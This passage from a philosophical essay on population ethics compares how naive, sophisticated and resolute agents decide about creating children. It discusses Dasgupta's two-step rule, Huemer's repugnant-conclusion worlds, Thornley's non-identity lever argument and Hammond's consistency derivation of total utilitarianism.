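Suppose a couple have 60 units of resources. A person with *C* units has a well-being of 60 − 600/*C*, so a life on fewer than 10 units is not worth living.

| Children | Share per person | Well-being per person | Value if *t* = 1 | Value if *t* = ½ |
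|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

A classical utilitarian couple have one child. A couple who give a possible child half weight have none, and would have one only if *t* were above two-thirds.

In this formula the lower weight affects whether the couple have a child, but not how they would treat it. If they could also choose the shares in advance, with *t* at one half, they would most prefer to keep about 22 units each and give the child 16. Suppose a child's company would add 2 to each parent's well-being. Before the birth, the couple value having a child with these unequal shares at 80.7, having none at 80, and having a child with equal shares at 79. A naive couple have the child, intending to keep the larger shares, but then divide everything equally because the child now counts in full. A sophisticated couple stay childless.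 A resolute couple have the child and keep the larger shares. Dasgupta's formula leaves out the unequal division, so it already assumes what the sophisticated couple predict, that they would share equally with a child.

Dasgupta models population over many generations as a game in which each generation takes the choices of later ones as given. Maskin objects that if the present generation had more children, its successors would probably choose differently. He recommends subgame perfect equilibrium, the counterpart of backward induction for games, in which each generation works out how later ones would respond to every choice it might make.

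### Moderate or demanding parenting

The same conflict is easier to see with three fixed options. Suppose a couple can stay childless, have a child and be moderately devoted parents, or have the same child and be very devoted ones.

| Option | Couple's combined welfare | Child's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 20 | – | 20 |
| Moderate parenting | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Demanding parenting | 18 | 12 | 30 |

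If the couple give a possible child no weight, they rank moderate parenting first, childlessness second and demanding parenting last. Once the child exists, they prefer demanding parenting to moderate. A naive couple therefore have the child, switch to demanding parenting and end up with 18. A sophisticated couple foresee the switch and stay childless at 20. A resolute couple keep to moderate parenting and get 22, which is 4 more for them than demanding parenting would give but 7 less for the child.

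Dasgupta also proposed a decision rule for choosing among all the options at once, which Broome (1996) examines in *The Welfare Economics of Population*. In its simplest form it has two steps:

1. Discard any outcome that is worse than another outcome with the same people, counting all of them equally.
2. From what remains, choose the outcome that is best for the necessary people, who will exist whatever happens.

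In the parenting case, the first step discards moderate parenting, because demanding parenting gives the same three people a higher total. The second step selects childlessness, which gives the couple 20 instead of 18.

Dasgupta's own second step gives possible people a weight, *t*, which the simple form sets to zero. Broome points out that if *t* is positive, a couple who would lose nothing by having a happy child ought to have one, which most people don't believe. In the parenting case, if *t* were above one-sixth, the couple would have to have the child and be very devoted parents.

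The rule agrees with backward induction here because its first step already solves the later node. That works when the first choice settles who will exist and the second settles only how well they live. It fails for Ivy's parents and the two clinic dates, where the later choice is again about whether she exists. Applied to all three outcomes together, the rule permits having Ivy at 100 or having no child, but not having her at 90. If the couple cancel the first appointment and then apply the rule afresh, only no child and Ivy at 90 remain. Because those outcomes contain different people, the first step discards neither, and the rule now permits having her at 90.

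Broome discusses a family with the same three kinds of outcome and notes that the rule breaks a standard condition of rational choice. Under that condition, if two options are both permissible, adding a third can't make one of them impermissible and leave the other permissible. But adding Ivy at 100 rules out Ivy at 90 and leaves childlessness permissible. Broome regards this as a merit of the rule, since most people's judgements about having children break the condition in the same way.

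### One million people and 99 million more

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, compares three worlds.

| World | Original million | Another 99 million | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | – | 100 million |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 million |
| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 million |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A, because the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. He argues that Z is better than A+, because the same people have higher total and average welfare, distributed more equally. Z is therefore better than A. With larger numbers, the argument leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, which Huemer accepts: for any world of very happy people, a large enough world of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

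The essay *Repugnance and replacement* explains that most person-affecting views accept Huemer's first two comparisons but rank A above Z, because the original people do far worse in Z and the others lose nothing by never existing. These pairwise rankings form a cycle.

Huemer's worlds fit easily into a decision tree, although he does not mean "adding" people as an event in time. At the first node, the original million can stay in A or bring the other 99 million into existence. If they create the others, the second choice is between A+ and Z. A necessitarian at the first node ranks A+ above A and A above Z. At the second node everyone counts, and Z is better than A+. If the million are naive, they create the others to gain one unit each and end up with 97 fewer units each than they had in A. If they are sophisticated, they stay in A. If they are resolute, they stop at A+, leaving 99 million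 people at 1 who could have had 3.

The two-step rule first discards A+, because Z is better for the same people, and then selects A over Z for the sake of the original million. Backward induction gives the same result. The rule also has an advantage over necessitarianism, since people who follow it plan to stay in A from the beginning and have no later change of mind to foresee or resist. Naive, sophisticated and resolute followers therefore all make the same choice. Only myopic followers, who compared A with A+ and ignored the later choice, would create the extra people and then move to Z.

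*Repugnance and replacement* goes through the verdicts of many views when all three worlds are available at once. Some of these verdicts change when the agent chooses in two stages and works backwards from the second.

| View | All three at once | In two stages, with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | A+ | A |
| Dasgupta's two-step rule | A | A |
| Harm-minimising | A | A |
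| Actualism | Z | A or Z |
| Thomas's asymmetric view | Z | A or Z |
| Total utilitarianism | Z | Z |
| Average utilitarianism | A | A |

Harm-minimisers choose A because the total shortfall there is 1 million units, compared with 198 million in A+ and 98 million in Z. On Thomas's view, one outcome beats another only if, when the two are compared alone, it involves less of this harm and has higher total welfare. An agent may choose any unbeaten outcome. A+ beats A and Z beats A+, but neither A nor Z beats the other, so only Z is unbeaten when all three are available.

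In the single choice, actualism and Thomas's view both forbid staying in A because A+ would be better for the original people. When the choice is staged, an agent with foresight knows that A+ would not last, and so compares A only with Z. Thomas's view then permits either option, and so does actualism, since an agent who stays in A makes only the original million actual. Staging the choice makes these two views more permissive, but under presentism and necessitarianism it leaves each existing person one unit worse off.

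It is strange to give up that unit. Huemer defends the step from A to A+ with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original people would rather have 101 than 100, and the new people, according to Huemer, would rather have a life at 1 than none. The two-step rule would also select A+ if Z were not available. The possibility of treating the new people better is therefore the reason they never exist, much as the offer to extend Frank's life was the reason not to create him. The original million would even have reason to give up as much as one unit each to make Z impossible.

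### If Z has one more person

The first step compares only outcomes with the same people, so adding one person can reverse the verdict. Suppose Z contains one extra person who exists in neither A nor A+, so that 100,000,001 people have a welfare of 3. The populations of A+ and Z now differ, and the first step discards nothing. The second step then selects A+ because it gives the necessary people a welfare of 101, even though Z is still better than A+ for everyone except the original million.

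Backward induction does not have this problem. Once the 99 million exist, moving to the enlarged Z would still raise the total welfare of existing people from 200 million to 300 million, whatever the agent thinks about the one person whose existence is still optional. A sophisticated necessitarian foresees the move and stays in A. The two-step rule therefore gives the same answer as backward induction only when the populations match.

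*Repugnance and replacement* suggests repairing the first step by discarding an outcome whenever another is better according to every theory in a chosen set. If the set contains total and average utilitarianism, the enlarged Z eliminates A+ because Z has a higher total and an average of 3 instead of 2. A survives because it has the highest average, and the second step selects it. This version also handles uncertainty about how many people there will be, as long as each theory can compare risky prospects.

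The result depends on which theories are in the set. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the set contains only critical-level theories that each subtract less than about 2, they all rank Z above A, and the first step discards A as well. Someone who wants to protect the existing people must therefore include a theory that ranks A above Z.

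If the 99 million new people in Z were different from those in A+, a rule that compares only outcomes with the same people would not rule out A+. Broome, who raises this point with a family of four, doubts that swapping one possible child for another should matter so much, and considers comparing all outcomes with the same *number* of people. But foresight doesn't support that change, because once one group of 99 million exists, nobody can exchange it for the other. The original people could therefore choose A+ without expecting to end up in Z.

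### Whose ranking should the parents follow?

Broome's main criticism is about what justifies the first step. He considers parents who have one child and are wondering whether to have a second. Each parent has a welfare of 4 whatever they do.

| Option | First child | Second child | Family total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second child, unequal treatment | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| No second child | 5 | – | 13 |
| Second child, equal treatment | 4 | 4 | 16 |

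The two-step rule discards unequal treatment and then advises against a second child. If it discards unequal treatment because the parents would treat the children equally once both existed, its first step is a prediction. But Broome notes that Dasgupta discusses only what people ought to do later, not what they will do, and that it would be naive to assume that people will do what they ought. Parents who expected to keep favouring the first child would have no reason based on foresight to discard the unequal option.

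The parents might also be able to fix the children's shares before the second child is conceived, perhaps through a trust, so that they have no later choice to make. Unequal treatment is best by their own ranking, which leaves out the second child. By that ranking, if they foresee that they would otherwise share equally, they have reason to commit to unequal shares. Dasgupta, whom Broome quotes, called it a deeper question whether such commitments would be "ethically defensible even if they were feasible", but did not explicitly answer it. Broome thinks the plausible answer is no. If the parents are choosing between the two ways of treating a second child, they ought to choose equality, even before the child exists.

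Most people would surely agree, but then the existing family should follow the ranking of a family that does not yet exist. Broome concludes that he no longer knows what it means to call unequal treatment "better" relative to the existing family, since "better" here means neither that it is in the family's interest nor that its members should pursue it. He also finds it implausible that the parents, who belong to both the smaller and the larger family, should work towards unequal treatment until conception and towards equal treatment afterwards.

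Broome also objects to the lower weight itself. Dasgupta defends it by comparing a family to a community whose members have claims on one another that outsiders lack. Broome answers that a possible child is not like an outsider with a weaker claim, because an outsider whom a community turns away is worse off, while a child who is never conceived has no interest in the matter.

In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta replies to the charge that his theory is incoherent because it provides no single ranking of outcomes. He argues that it would be incoherent only if we evaluated outcomes "from nowhere", and in his theory the evaluation depends on which state of affairs we are judging from. His reply builds on *Lives and well-being* (1988), where he argued that non-existence is not a state a person can be in, and that we shouldn't expect one overall ethical ordering when we are choosing the number of future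 people.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who insists on a single ranking, but it helps less with the trust. The parents know both standpoints and that they will soon move from one to the other, and they have to decide now which should govern the document they are about to sign. Foresight supports the present standpoint, while Broome's intuition supports the later one. The two-step rule gives the same answer as Broome's intuition, so it agrees with backward induction only for parents who can't bind themselves.

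*Repugnance and replacement* gives a reason for the first step that doesn't rely on prediction. Its author imagines being one of the original million and judges that choosing A+ would be too selfish when the much fairer Z was available. Staying in A hurts only the people who decide to stay. That explains why the million might feel more comfortable in A, but the people treated unfairly in A+ would still have lives worth living, and A does nothing for them.

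### Escaping the Parent Trap

The parenting case fits the pattern that Campbell and Kaczmarek call the Parent Trap, since the child would gain 7 from demanding instead of moderate parenting and the couple would lose only 4. Under actualism, as in Wilma's case, they can avoid wrongdoing only by having the child and being very devoted parents.

Thomas's view has the same problem when the couple choose among all three options at once. Moderate parenting beats childlessness, and demanding parenting beats moderate, so demanding parenting is the only unbeaten option. The two-step rule avoids this by removing moderate parenting before it can count against childlessness. Harm-minimising views also permit the couple to stay childless, since the shortfalls are 2 for childlessness, 4 for demanding parenting and 7 for moderate. A necessitarian avoids the problem too, but only by choosing moderate parenting,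 and in Wilma's case the same reasoning recommends having the miserable child.

Campbell and Kaczmarek give a more realistic example. A couple in a poor country would be happier raising a child than staying childless, but the child would do better living with distant relatives in a rich country. Actualism requires them to have the child and send it away. The two-step rule removes that duty, but it also forbids them to have the child and raise it at home, however good its life there would be. If sending it away would leave them worse off than having no child, they must stay childless. Few parents do everything that would benefit their children more than it would burden the parents themselves. Taken literally, the rule implies that all other parents should have done more or had no children, which is a serious drawback to avoiding the trap this way.

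One explanation may be that parents have a right to put their own interests first. Dasgupta justifies the lower weight with a similar idea, which Maskin traces to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people may favour themselves to some extent. Campbell and Kaczmarek test such explanations by imagining that the decision belongs to an outsider whose own welfare is not at stake. It still seems permissible for the outsider to leave Wilma childless when creating a happy child would make her worse off. If so, a parent's right to favour herself can't be the whole explanation. The same test counts against Dasgupta's justification, because an official deciding for the couple would have no such right and would apparently have to give the possible child full weight.

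The two-step rule does worst when a parent can only remain childless or create someone with a hellish life and benefit slightly herself. Campbell and Kaczmarek's own attempts at repair also failed in this case. The two outcomes contain different people, so the first step discards neither. In the second step, only the parent counts, so the rule requires her to create the child. Giving possible people a small positive weight would not solve this, because a slight enough misery could still count for less than the parent's gain.

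*Repugnance and replacement* proposes adding optional people with bad lives to those who count in the second step. In one version, every miserable life counts in full against creating it, however many happy people would come with it. In the other, the happy lives of optional people can cancel the miserable ones but can never make the sum positive. Suppose a policy would create one person at −10 and ten people at 5, with no effect on anyone else. The first version forbids the policy, while the second ranks it equal to doing nothing. Both versions would stop the parent from creating the hellish life and would still keep the original million in A.

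## Two separate decisions about two different children

In its simplest form, Dasgupta's two-step rule is a narrow view because it lets a couple have a barely happy child instead of a different, very happy one when neither child would affect anyone else. Philosophers have worked out in detail several wide views, which require the couple to have the happier child. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* offers one as an answer to the non-identity problem, which is to explain what is wrong with creating the less happy person when nobody ends up worse off.

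*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (Thornley 2024) argues that wide views run into trouble when the agent decides about the two children separately. In the single choice, the agent creates either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100, and a wide view forbids creating Amy. In Thornley's Two-Shot Non-Identity case, the agent first decides whether to create Amy and then, once that decision is final, whether to create Bobby. Neither decision changes how well the other child or anyone else would live. For now, suppose the agent knows about both decisions from the start.

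| First node | Second node | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| create Amy | create Bobby | 1 | 100 |
| create Amy | decline | 1 | – |
| decline | create Bobby | – | 100 |
| decline | decline | – | – |

Person-affecting views permit either option in each decision taken alone. So the agent may create Amy and, years later, decline to create Bobby. The agent then ends up with only Amy when she could have had only Bobby, which the wide view forbade in the single choice.

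She could judge whole plans instead. The plan that ends with only Amy is then wrong, and the other three are permissible. But if she has already created Amy, she must create Bobby, perhaps decades later. If she had not created Amy, she would have been free not to create Bobby.

### Tying the levers together

In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley (writing as EJT, 2024) turns this into a proof. An agent can pull one lever to create Amy. Bobby will come into existence unless she later pulls a second lever. Pulling both therefore results in only Amy. If someone ties the levers together, she can only pull both or neither, so she faces the single choice again.

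The revised version of the argument rests on four claims.

1. When the levers are tied together, pulling both is wrong.
2. Whether pulling both is wrong doesn't depend on whether the levers are tied.
3. Pulling Amy's lever is not wrong when the levers are separate.
4. Whether pulling Bobby's lever is wrong doesn't depend on what the agent did with Amy's.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that it is wrong to pull both levers one after the other. Pulling Amy's lever isn't wrong, so pulling Bobby's afterwards must be. Claim 4 then implies that pulling Bobby's lever is wrong even if Amy never exists. But pulling it just means declining to create Bobby, so the agent is required to create a happy person, which contradicts every person-affecting view.

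Anyone who holds a wide view accepts claim 1 and has to reject one of the others. Thornley matches each possible rejection with a strategy for choosing over time.

| Claim rejected | Strategy it resembles | What the agent may end up with |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | myopic | any of the four outcomes |
| 3 | sophisticated | only Bobby, or nobody |
| 4 | resolute | both children, only Bobby, or nobody |

Naive choice, which is not on the list, protects the agent no better than myopic choice. A naive agent could create Amy while planning to create Bobby too. But when she reached Bobby's lever, she would judge the matter afresh and find that she was free to decline.

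The proof also assumes that if a series of choices is wrong, some single choice in it is wrong. Thornley's post mentions the alternative, on which each pull is permissible and only the pair is wrong. That is little help to an agent deciding whether to pull Bobby's lever, because it permits her to pull it even though doing so would complete the wrong pair.

### Doing in two steps what is wrong in one

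Rejecting claim 2 means that an agent may create only Amy by pulling two levers but not by pulling one. Thornley finds this implausible because it makes no difference to Amy or Bobby whether the agent pulls the levers together or one after the other.

Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers also matters because the agent can no longer create both children or neither. Perhaps creating only Amy is wrong only when those options are missing. Thornley answers with a case in which the agent has four buttons, one for each outcome in the tree. On Risberg's suggestion, the agent may press the button for only Amy, even though the button for only Bobby is right beside it. Strictly, a wide view could allow this, because its definition covers only the choice between the two children. But someone who believes that we shouldn't create a barely happy person instead of a very happy one is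 unlikely to change their mind just because they could also have created nobody.

### Not creating Amy in case Bobby never follows

If pulling Amy's lever is wrong, that is presumably because the agent might later decline to create Bobby. She risks creating only Amy if she pulls the lever, and avoids that risk if she doesn't. For a similar reason, Gustafsson's precautionary principle kept Ivy's parents from cancelling their appointment.

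The precaution looks much worse when the decisions concern two different children. Cancelling the appointment cost Ivy her chance at a welfare of 100, but creating Amy takes nothing from Bobby. Even when Thornley raises Amy's welfare to 99, it is still wrong to create her. If creating Bobby afterwards can't undo that wrong, the agent can't have both children without acting wrongly, though both would have excellent lives. Couples who could give a child a better life by waiting a few years would have to wait until they could do no better.

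A less cautious agent could create Amy if she were sure she would later create Bobby, but she can't establish that by backward induction. If her past has no bearing on what she may do at Bobby's lever, either choice there is permissible, so she can't work out in advance which she will make.

### Asking a friend about her past

The remaining option is to let the earlier decision determine what the agent may do later. Thornley imagines a friend who is thinking of having a child and asks for advice. Normally we would ask how the child's life would go and how the child would affect other people. On this view, we also have to ask which children the friend has had, and which she could have had but didn't.

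| What the friend did about an earlier child | The new child would be happier | The new child would be less happy |
|---|---|---|
| had the child | must have the new child | free to choose |
| declined | free to choose | must not have the new child |

The prohibition in the table is harder to accept than the duty. Suppose a couple decline to have Clara, who would have had a welfare of 101, and decades later can have Bobby, who would have a welfare of 100. Under the prohibition they must remain childless, because if they had Bobby, they would have created a less happy child when they could have created a happier one instead. Yet Bobby's life would be wonderful, no one would be worse off for it, and his welfare would be only one unit lower than Clara's would have been.

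The rule against choosing something worse than an option already turned down gives the same kind of verdict about Ivy. But if Ivy got 90, she could complain that she might have had 100, whereas Bobby could never have had Clara's life. Taking the past into account therefore protected Ivy from a loss, but it protects nobody in Bobby's case.

The duty in the table can also grow to cover more children. Suppose a couple will have four chances to have a child, with welfare levels of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and they have the first child. If they decline any of the other three, they will have passed up a happier child whom they could have had instead of the first. They can avoid wrongdoing only by having all four. Real parents would usually be excused, because another child takes money and sleep and sometimes harms their health, and a wide view requires the happier child only when other things are equal.

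Two people deciding about the same child may also have different pasts. If the friend had Amy with a former husband, and her new husband has never had the chance to become a father, he is free to decide against Bobby but she isn't.

Thornley adds that a view with this duty is no longer fully person-affecting, since it sometimes requires us to create a happy person when all else is equal. A parent who has had one child would be less free than someone who has had none.

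Some duties do depend on what a person has already done. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* discusses Joe Horton's case of two children who face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, but saving only one child seems wrong. Similarly, a wide view that judges whole plans permits creating both children or neither, but not creating only Amy.

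Horton's case can also happen in stages. If a rescuer has already given up her arms to save one child and can now save the other without further harm to herself, she surely must, although she had no duty to save either at the start. Her earlier choice matters because the second rescue no longer requires a sacrifice. Creating Amy neither reduces the sacrifice involved in creating Bobby nor makes Bobby's life better. The rescuer also faces a child who will die without her, whereas Bobby does not yet exist. Horton's case therefore shows that "both or neither, but not one" can be reasonable, but it doesn't explain why this should hold for Amy and Bobby.

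### Chances that nobody foresaw

So far the agent has known about both decisions, but one of Thornley's readers thinks much of the strangeness disappears if she doesn't. The reader describes a man who can have at most two children, because only two batches of his sperm remain. A child from batch A would be blind in one eye, while a child from batch B would see normally. If he wants one child and can use either batch, it is wrong to use A. But suppose he believes the clinic has lost B. He has a child from A, and then the clinic finds B. He can reasonably say that one child is enough. He has ended up with the outcome he should have avoided, but through bad luck.

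This seems right, and it means that a sensible wide view shouldn't hold people to comparisons they had no chance to make. That spares the friend many of the questions about her past. Thornley answers that it doesn't help when she did know. The duty to have Bobby returns if she had Amy knowing that she could have him decades later, and the prohibition returns if she knowingly declined Clara.

The same reader objects that Amy and Bobby have no identities before anyone creates them, so the options should specify only how many people there will be and how happy they will be. Thornley restates the case with two pairs of gametes, one of which would produce a person with welfare 1 and the other a person with welfare 100. The agent decides about each pair in turn, and the argument still holds.

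A wide view could instead say that creating just Amy is wrong only if the agent already intended not to create Bobby when she created Amy. Thornley doubts that intentions ever affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether the person deserves blame for it.

Gloor defends the appeal to intentions by arguing that someone who creates only Amy, when they could easily have created only Bobby, shows that they gave almost no thought to the interests of possible people. If Amy and Bobby chose a policy without knowing which of them would get the life at 1 and which the life at 100, they might want both lives created, or neither, or only the better one, but never only the worse one. The fault is carelessness, so it is less serious when the alternative is more demanding. A couple who refuse to delay a pregnancy by a few months to spare a child a serious illness act badly, because waiting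 is easy. A 20-year-old who wants a child now, but knows that embryo selection will allow a much happier one in 15 years, would be admirable for waiting but doesn't have to. Once she has had the child, whether to have a second is a new decision, and her choice at 20 has no bearing on it.

This fits ordinary judgements about parents better than any of the stricter rules. Part of the reason may be that most people want only a few children, so having one now often means not having another later. The 20-year-old's decision is then close to the single choice, in which one child takes the other's place. With the levers, creating Amy does not affect Bobby's prospects, and it is harder to say what the agent was careless about in doing so.

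### Binding oneself to have the second child

St. Jules also puts the mistake at the earlier step, but describes it differently. An agent acts wrongly in creating Amy if she hasn't by then bound herself, psychologically or physically, to create Bobby as well. Once Amy exists, the agent can no longer bring about a world with only Bobby, so she does nothing further wrong if she doesn't create him. St. Jules compares her with Parfit's hitchhiker, who would also be free not to pay if he somehow reached town without having bound himself to do so.

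After an exchange with Thornley, St. Jules arrives at a general rule that a plan leading to only Amy is wrong if a plan leading to only Bobby is still available. This rules out pressing the button for only Amy or pulling the tied levers. When the levers are separate, it rules out setting out to pull both. At Bobby's lever, the rule depends only on what can still happen, as separability requires, so nobody has to ask the friend about her past. It also lets parents have both children without doing wrong, which the more cautious rule did not.

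St. Jules grants that pulling Bobby's lever may now be permissible in a case where pulling the tied pair would not be, and sees little wrong with that. Pulling the tied pair creates Amy and prevents Bobby, while pulling Bobby's lever when Amy already exists only prevents Bobby. Acts with different effects can differ in whether they are permissible.

That is a fair answer to the charge that the rule depends on something irrelevant, but the rule is still lenient towards people who ignore it. Someone who creates Amy without committing to anything has done wrong, but may then stop at one barely happy child and needn't put matters right.

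Thornley asks why the agent should bind herself. The hitchhiker has an obvious reason to bind himself, because otherwise he will die in the desert. But binding herself to create Bobby does nothing for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that must be because existing is better for him than never existing, and then we would seem to have to create him even when he is the only child in question. Thornley also considers the case where the agent can't bind herself. When she reaches Bobby's lever, a wide view must either require her to create him because of what she did before, or permit her to end up with only Amy through choices that would have been wrong if the levers were tied together.

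St. Jules replies that an agent's moral views can give her a reason to bind herself, even if doing so benefits no particular person. On the view this reply borrows from the philosopher Johann Frick, if a person exists, their welfare is a standard for how well things go. Similarly, it is better to make a promise you will keep than one you will break, but making a promise and keeping it is no better than making none. Creating only Bobby is likewise better than creating only Amy, because his life meets its standard more fully, but it is no better than creating nobody.

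The comparison with promises explains the verdict in the single choice well, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that an agent who creates Amy should commit herself to creating Bobby. Someone who makes a promise and keeps it badly doesn't make up for that by making another and keeping it well. By the same reasoning, a world with both children is no better than a world with only Amy. The agent who commits herself would avoid wrongdoing without bringing about an outcome that is any better on her own view.

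### Narrow views and a third option

None of this troubles someone with a narrow view, who thinks that creating only Amy is permissible even in the single choice and so can consistently permit it when the choice comes in two steps. Thornley challenges narrow views with a different case, Expanded Non-Identity, in which the agent makes one choice among three options: Amy alone at 1, Bobby alone at 100, or both at 10. If she may still create Amy alone, she may pass over an option that is better for Amy, adds another person with a good life and treats the two equally. If she may create both, she may leave Bobby 90 units worse off just to add a mediocre life, and the loss could be as large as we like if Bobby's life were even better in the option where only he is created. If she must create Bobby alone, then adding the option of creating both, which is itself wrong, has made it wrong to create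 Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry and, on hearing that there was also cherry, switched to blueberry.

St. Jules would accept the last of these verdicts. The cherry pie story is funny because nothing about cherry pie could explain the switch, whereas a narrow view can explain why the agent changes her mind. Once both children could exist together, Amy alone is worse for Amy than the shared option, and the shared option is far worse for Bobby than existing alone. Broome defended Dasgupta's rule against a similar charge. But St. Jules adds that an agent choosing only between Amy and Bobby may not know whether an option like the shared one will turn up later, so she has some reason to choose Bobby from the start, as she would on a wide view.

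## One standard for the whole decision tree

Thornley's argument about Amy and Bobby assumes that tying two levers together can't change whether it is wrong to pull both. The general form of this assumption is that two decision trees with the same possible outcomes also have the same acceptable outcomes, however the choices are arranged. An agent whose choices fit this principle can judge whole plans by their results, regardless of how many steps they take.

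In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (1988), Peter Hammond, the economist who published the example of the potential addict, studied decision trees whose outcomes differ in who exists. He showed that classical utilitarianism follows from consistent behaviour in all such trees, combined with a form of ethical liberalism, the irrelevance of distant ancestors and a weak continuity condition.

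### What consistency rules out

A later version, by Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out the steps with slightly different requirements. An ethical theory, as he defines it, specifies which moves are acceptable at every node. There may be several at a single node. He requires three things of such a theory:

- It covers every finite decision tree, including purely hypothetical ones.
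- It accepts the same moves at a node whether the node belongs to a larger tree or begins a new tree containing only what can still happen.
- It accepts the same outcomes in any two trees that make the same outcomes available.

The requirement about nodes is a version of separability. Hammond considers it almost a tautology, because an agent who has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree, and earlier recommendations no longer have force. If an earlier resolution matters ethically, he would include whether the agent keeps or breaks it in the description of the outcomes.

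Together, these requirements exclude circular rankings. Most person-affecting views rank Huemer's world A+ above A, Z above A+, and A above Z. Suppose all three are available and a theory permits A. We can arrange the tree so that the last choice is between A and A+. The agent would then choose A+, so she could never end up in A. Similarly, a last choice between A+ and Z rules out A+, and one between Z and A rules out Z. So none of the three worlds is permitted in every arrangement of the tree.

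A neutral range fails too. Suppose Ivy's parents can have her at 100, have her at 90, or have no child. Between any two of these outcomes, they may choose either, except that they may not choose 90 over 100.

- If the last choice is between 100 and 90, they never choose 90, so 90 must be unacceptable in every arrangement.
- If the last choice is between 90 and no child, both are acceptable there. The only way to exclude 90 is to require the parents to choose 100 at the first step, which also excludes having no child.
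- If the last choice is between 100 and no child, both are acceptable there, so having no child can't be excluded while 100 is accepted.

The answer about childlessness differs between the second and third arrangements, although the outcomes are the same. A theory that meets all three requirements must therefore rank outcomes completely and without cycles, which is Hammond's general result.

His trees can also contain chance nodes, where something like a coin toss determines what happens next. The requirements then imply that if one prospect is better than another, a coin toss between the better prospect and some third prospect is better than a coin toss between the worse prospect and that same third one. If the theory also satisfies continuity, which prevents it from giving one consideration absolute priority however small its probability, it must maximise the expected value of some measure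 of outcomes.

### From one person at a time to a total

The argument so far doesn't require the measure to be a sum of people's welfare. Hammond derives the sum by adding two requirements about individuals. One is that only each person's own prospects matter, not how they are correlated with other people's. A coin toss that makes Alice and Bob either both happy or both miserable is then as good as one that makes one happy and the other miserable, since each has an even chance of being happy either way. Someone who cares about equality might reject this.

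The other requirement is that when a decision affects only one person, society should do what is right for that person's sake, however well or badly everyone else is doing.

Now suppose two policies give everyone the same expected welfare as each other, though by different routes. Start with one policy and replace each person's prospects, one person at a time, with their prospects under the other. Each replacement affects only one person and leaves that person's expected welfare unchanged, so society is indifferent to it. After the last replacement, the first policy has become the second, so society must be indifferent between the two policies. The value of a policy therefore depends only on each person's expected welfare. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it must then be a weighted sum. Hammond builds the weights into the scales for individual welfare, which leaves a plain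 sum:

*W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ*

Hammond lets the population vary by treating non-existence as a condition that a potential person can be in. If Bob will never exist whatever the agent does, any decision is acceptable on his behalf. All outcomes without Bob therefore have the same value for him. Hammond sets that value at zero, so only people who exist contribute to the sum.

In Hammond's framework, the choice of whether to create Bob, if it affects nobody else, affects only Bob, so there must be a ranking of his possible lives against his never existing. Dasgupta would object to this step, since he denied that non-existence is a state a person can be in. But rejecting the step doesn't make a neutral range consistent with the earlier requirements, because the argument about Ivy's parents made no claim about what non-existence is like for her.

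Hammond defines the *w* in the formula by what we ought to do when only one person is affected, not by how happy that person is. Its levels also matter for choices about creation. If Bobby's life has a higher *w* than Amy's, society does better to create Bobby than Amy, as wide views require. If his *w* is twice hers, one life like Bobby's is worth two like Amy's.

### Leaving out distant ancestors

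In 1988 Hammond assumed the irrelevance of distant ancestors, a requirement that average utilitarianism can't easily meet. Suppose an old man has a lifetime welfare of 2 and a young woman has 10. After he dies, she could have a child with a welfare of 8, and nothing she does will affect his welfare or her own.

While he is alive, the average is 6 without the child and about 6.7 with the child, so she plans to have it. If she leaves him out of the average once he is dead, it is 10 without the child and 9 with the child, so she decides against it. She has learned nothing new, since she always knew he would die first. Averaging this way is dynamically inconsistent, even though it gives no priority to existing people over possible ones.

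She could avoid it by keeping the dead in the average, but then whether she should have a child depends on how well people lived in the Stone Age. A total utilitarian has neither problem, because the child adds 8 to the total whether or not the old man is included.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, require that a comparison of two alternatives not depend on the welfare of people whose lives are over and who fare the same in both. Even when the population is fixed, this requirement, together with continuity, impartiality and a Pareto principle, implies that the comparison must also ignore living people whom the choice doesn't affect. The resulting rule is additive, although it may transform each person's welfare before adding, for example to give more weight to the badly off.

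### Hammond's ways round the repugnant conclusion

Classical utilitarianism seems to imply the repugnant conclusion, which Huemer accepts. In 1988, Hammond suggested two ways to avoid it. The first is to deny that people's interests extend to the circumstances of their birth, so that the many small benefits of being born no longer add up to a large one. The second, which he preferred, is to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families.

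Suppose each additional child would have a welfare of 1 but would reduce its parents' welfare by 2. Every birth would then lower total welfare, however many there were. This is a good reason not to aim for a vast population in practice. But in Huemer's comparison, everyone in Z has a welfare of 3 after subtracting any such losses, so the parents' interests can't change the ranking. They are also irrelevant when nobody has to be a parent, as when the agency created Ned on Mara's island.

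In 1992, Hammond relied on defining zero as the level of welfare at which it becomes right to create someone, which may be well above the level at which a person is glad to be alive. Suppose lives are worth living above 0 on an ordinary scale but worth creating only above 8. We then subtract 8 from each person's welfare before adding, so barely good lives lower the total. A large enough population at 9 would still be better than any population of very happy people, but this conclusion is easier to accept because a life at 9 is quite good.

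However, lives between 0 and 8 now count against creating the people who would live them. A hundred people at 6 contribute −200, while ten miserable people at −5 contribute only −130. If we had to create one group or the other, we would have to create the miserable people. A different formula for *w* wouldn't remove the problem, because as long as some lives worth living have a negative value, enough of them will add up to something worse than one miserable life.

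### Three requirements that conflict

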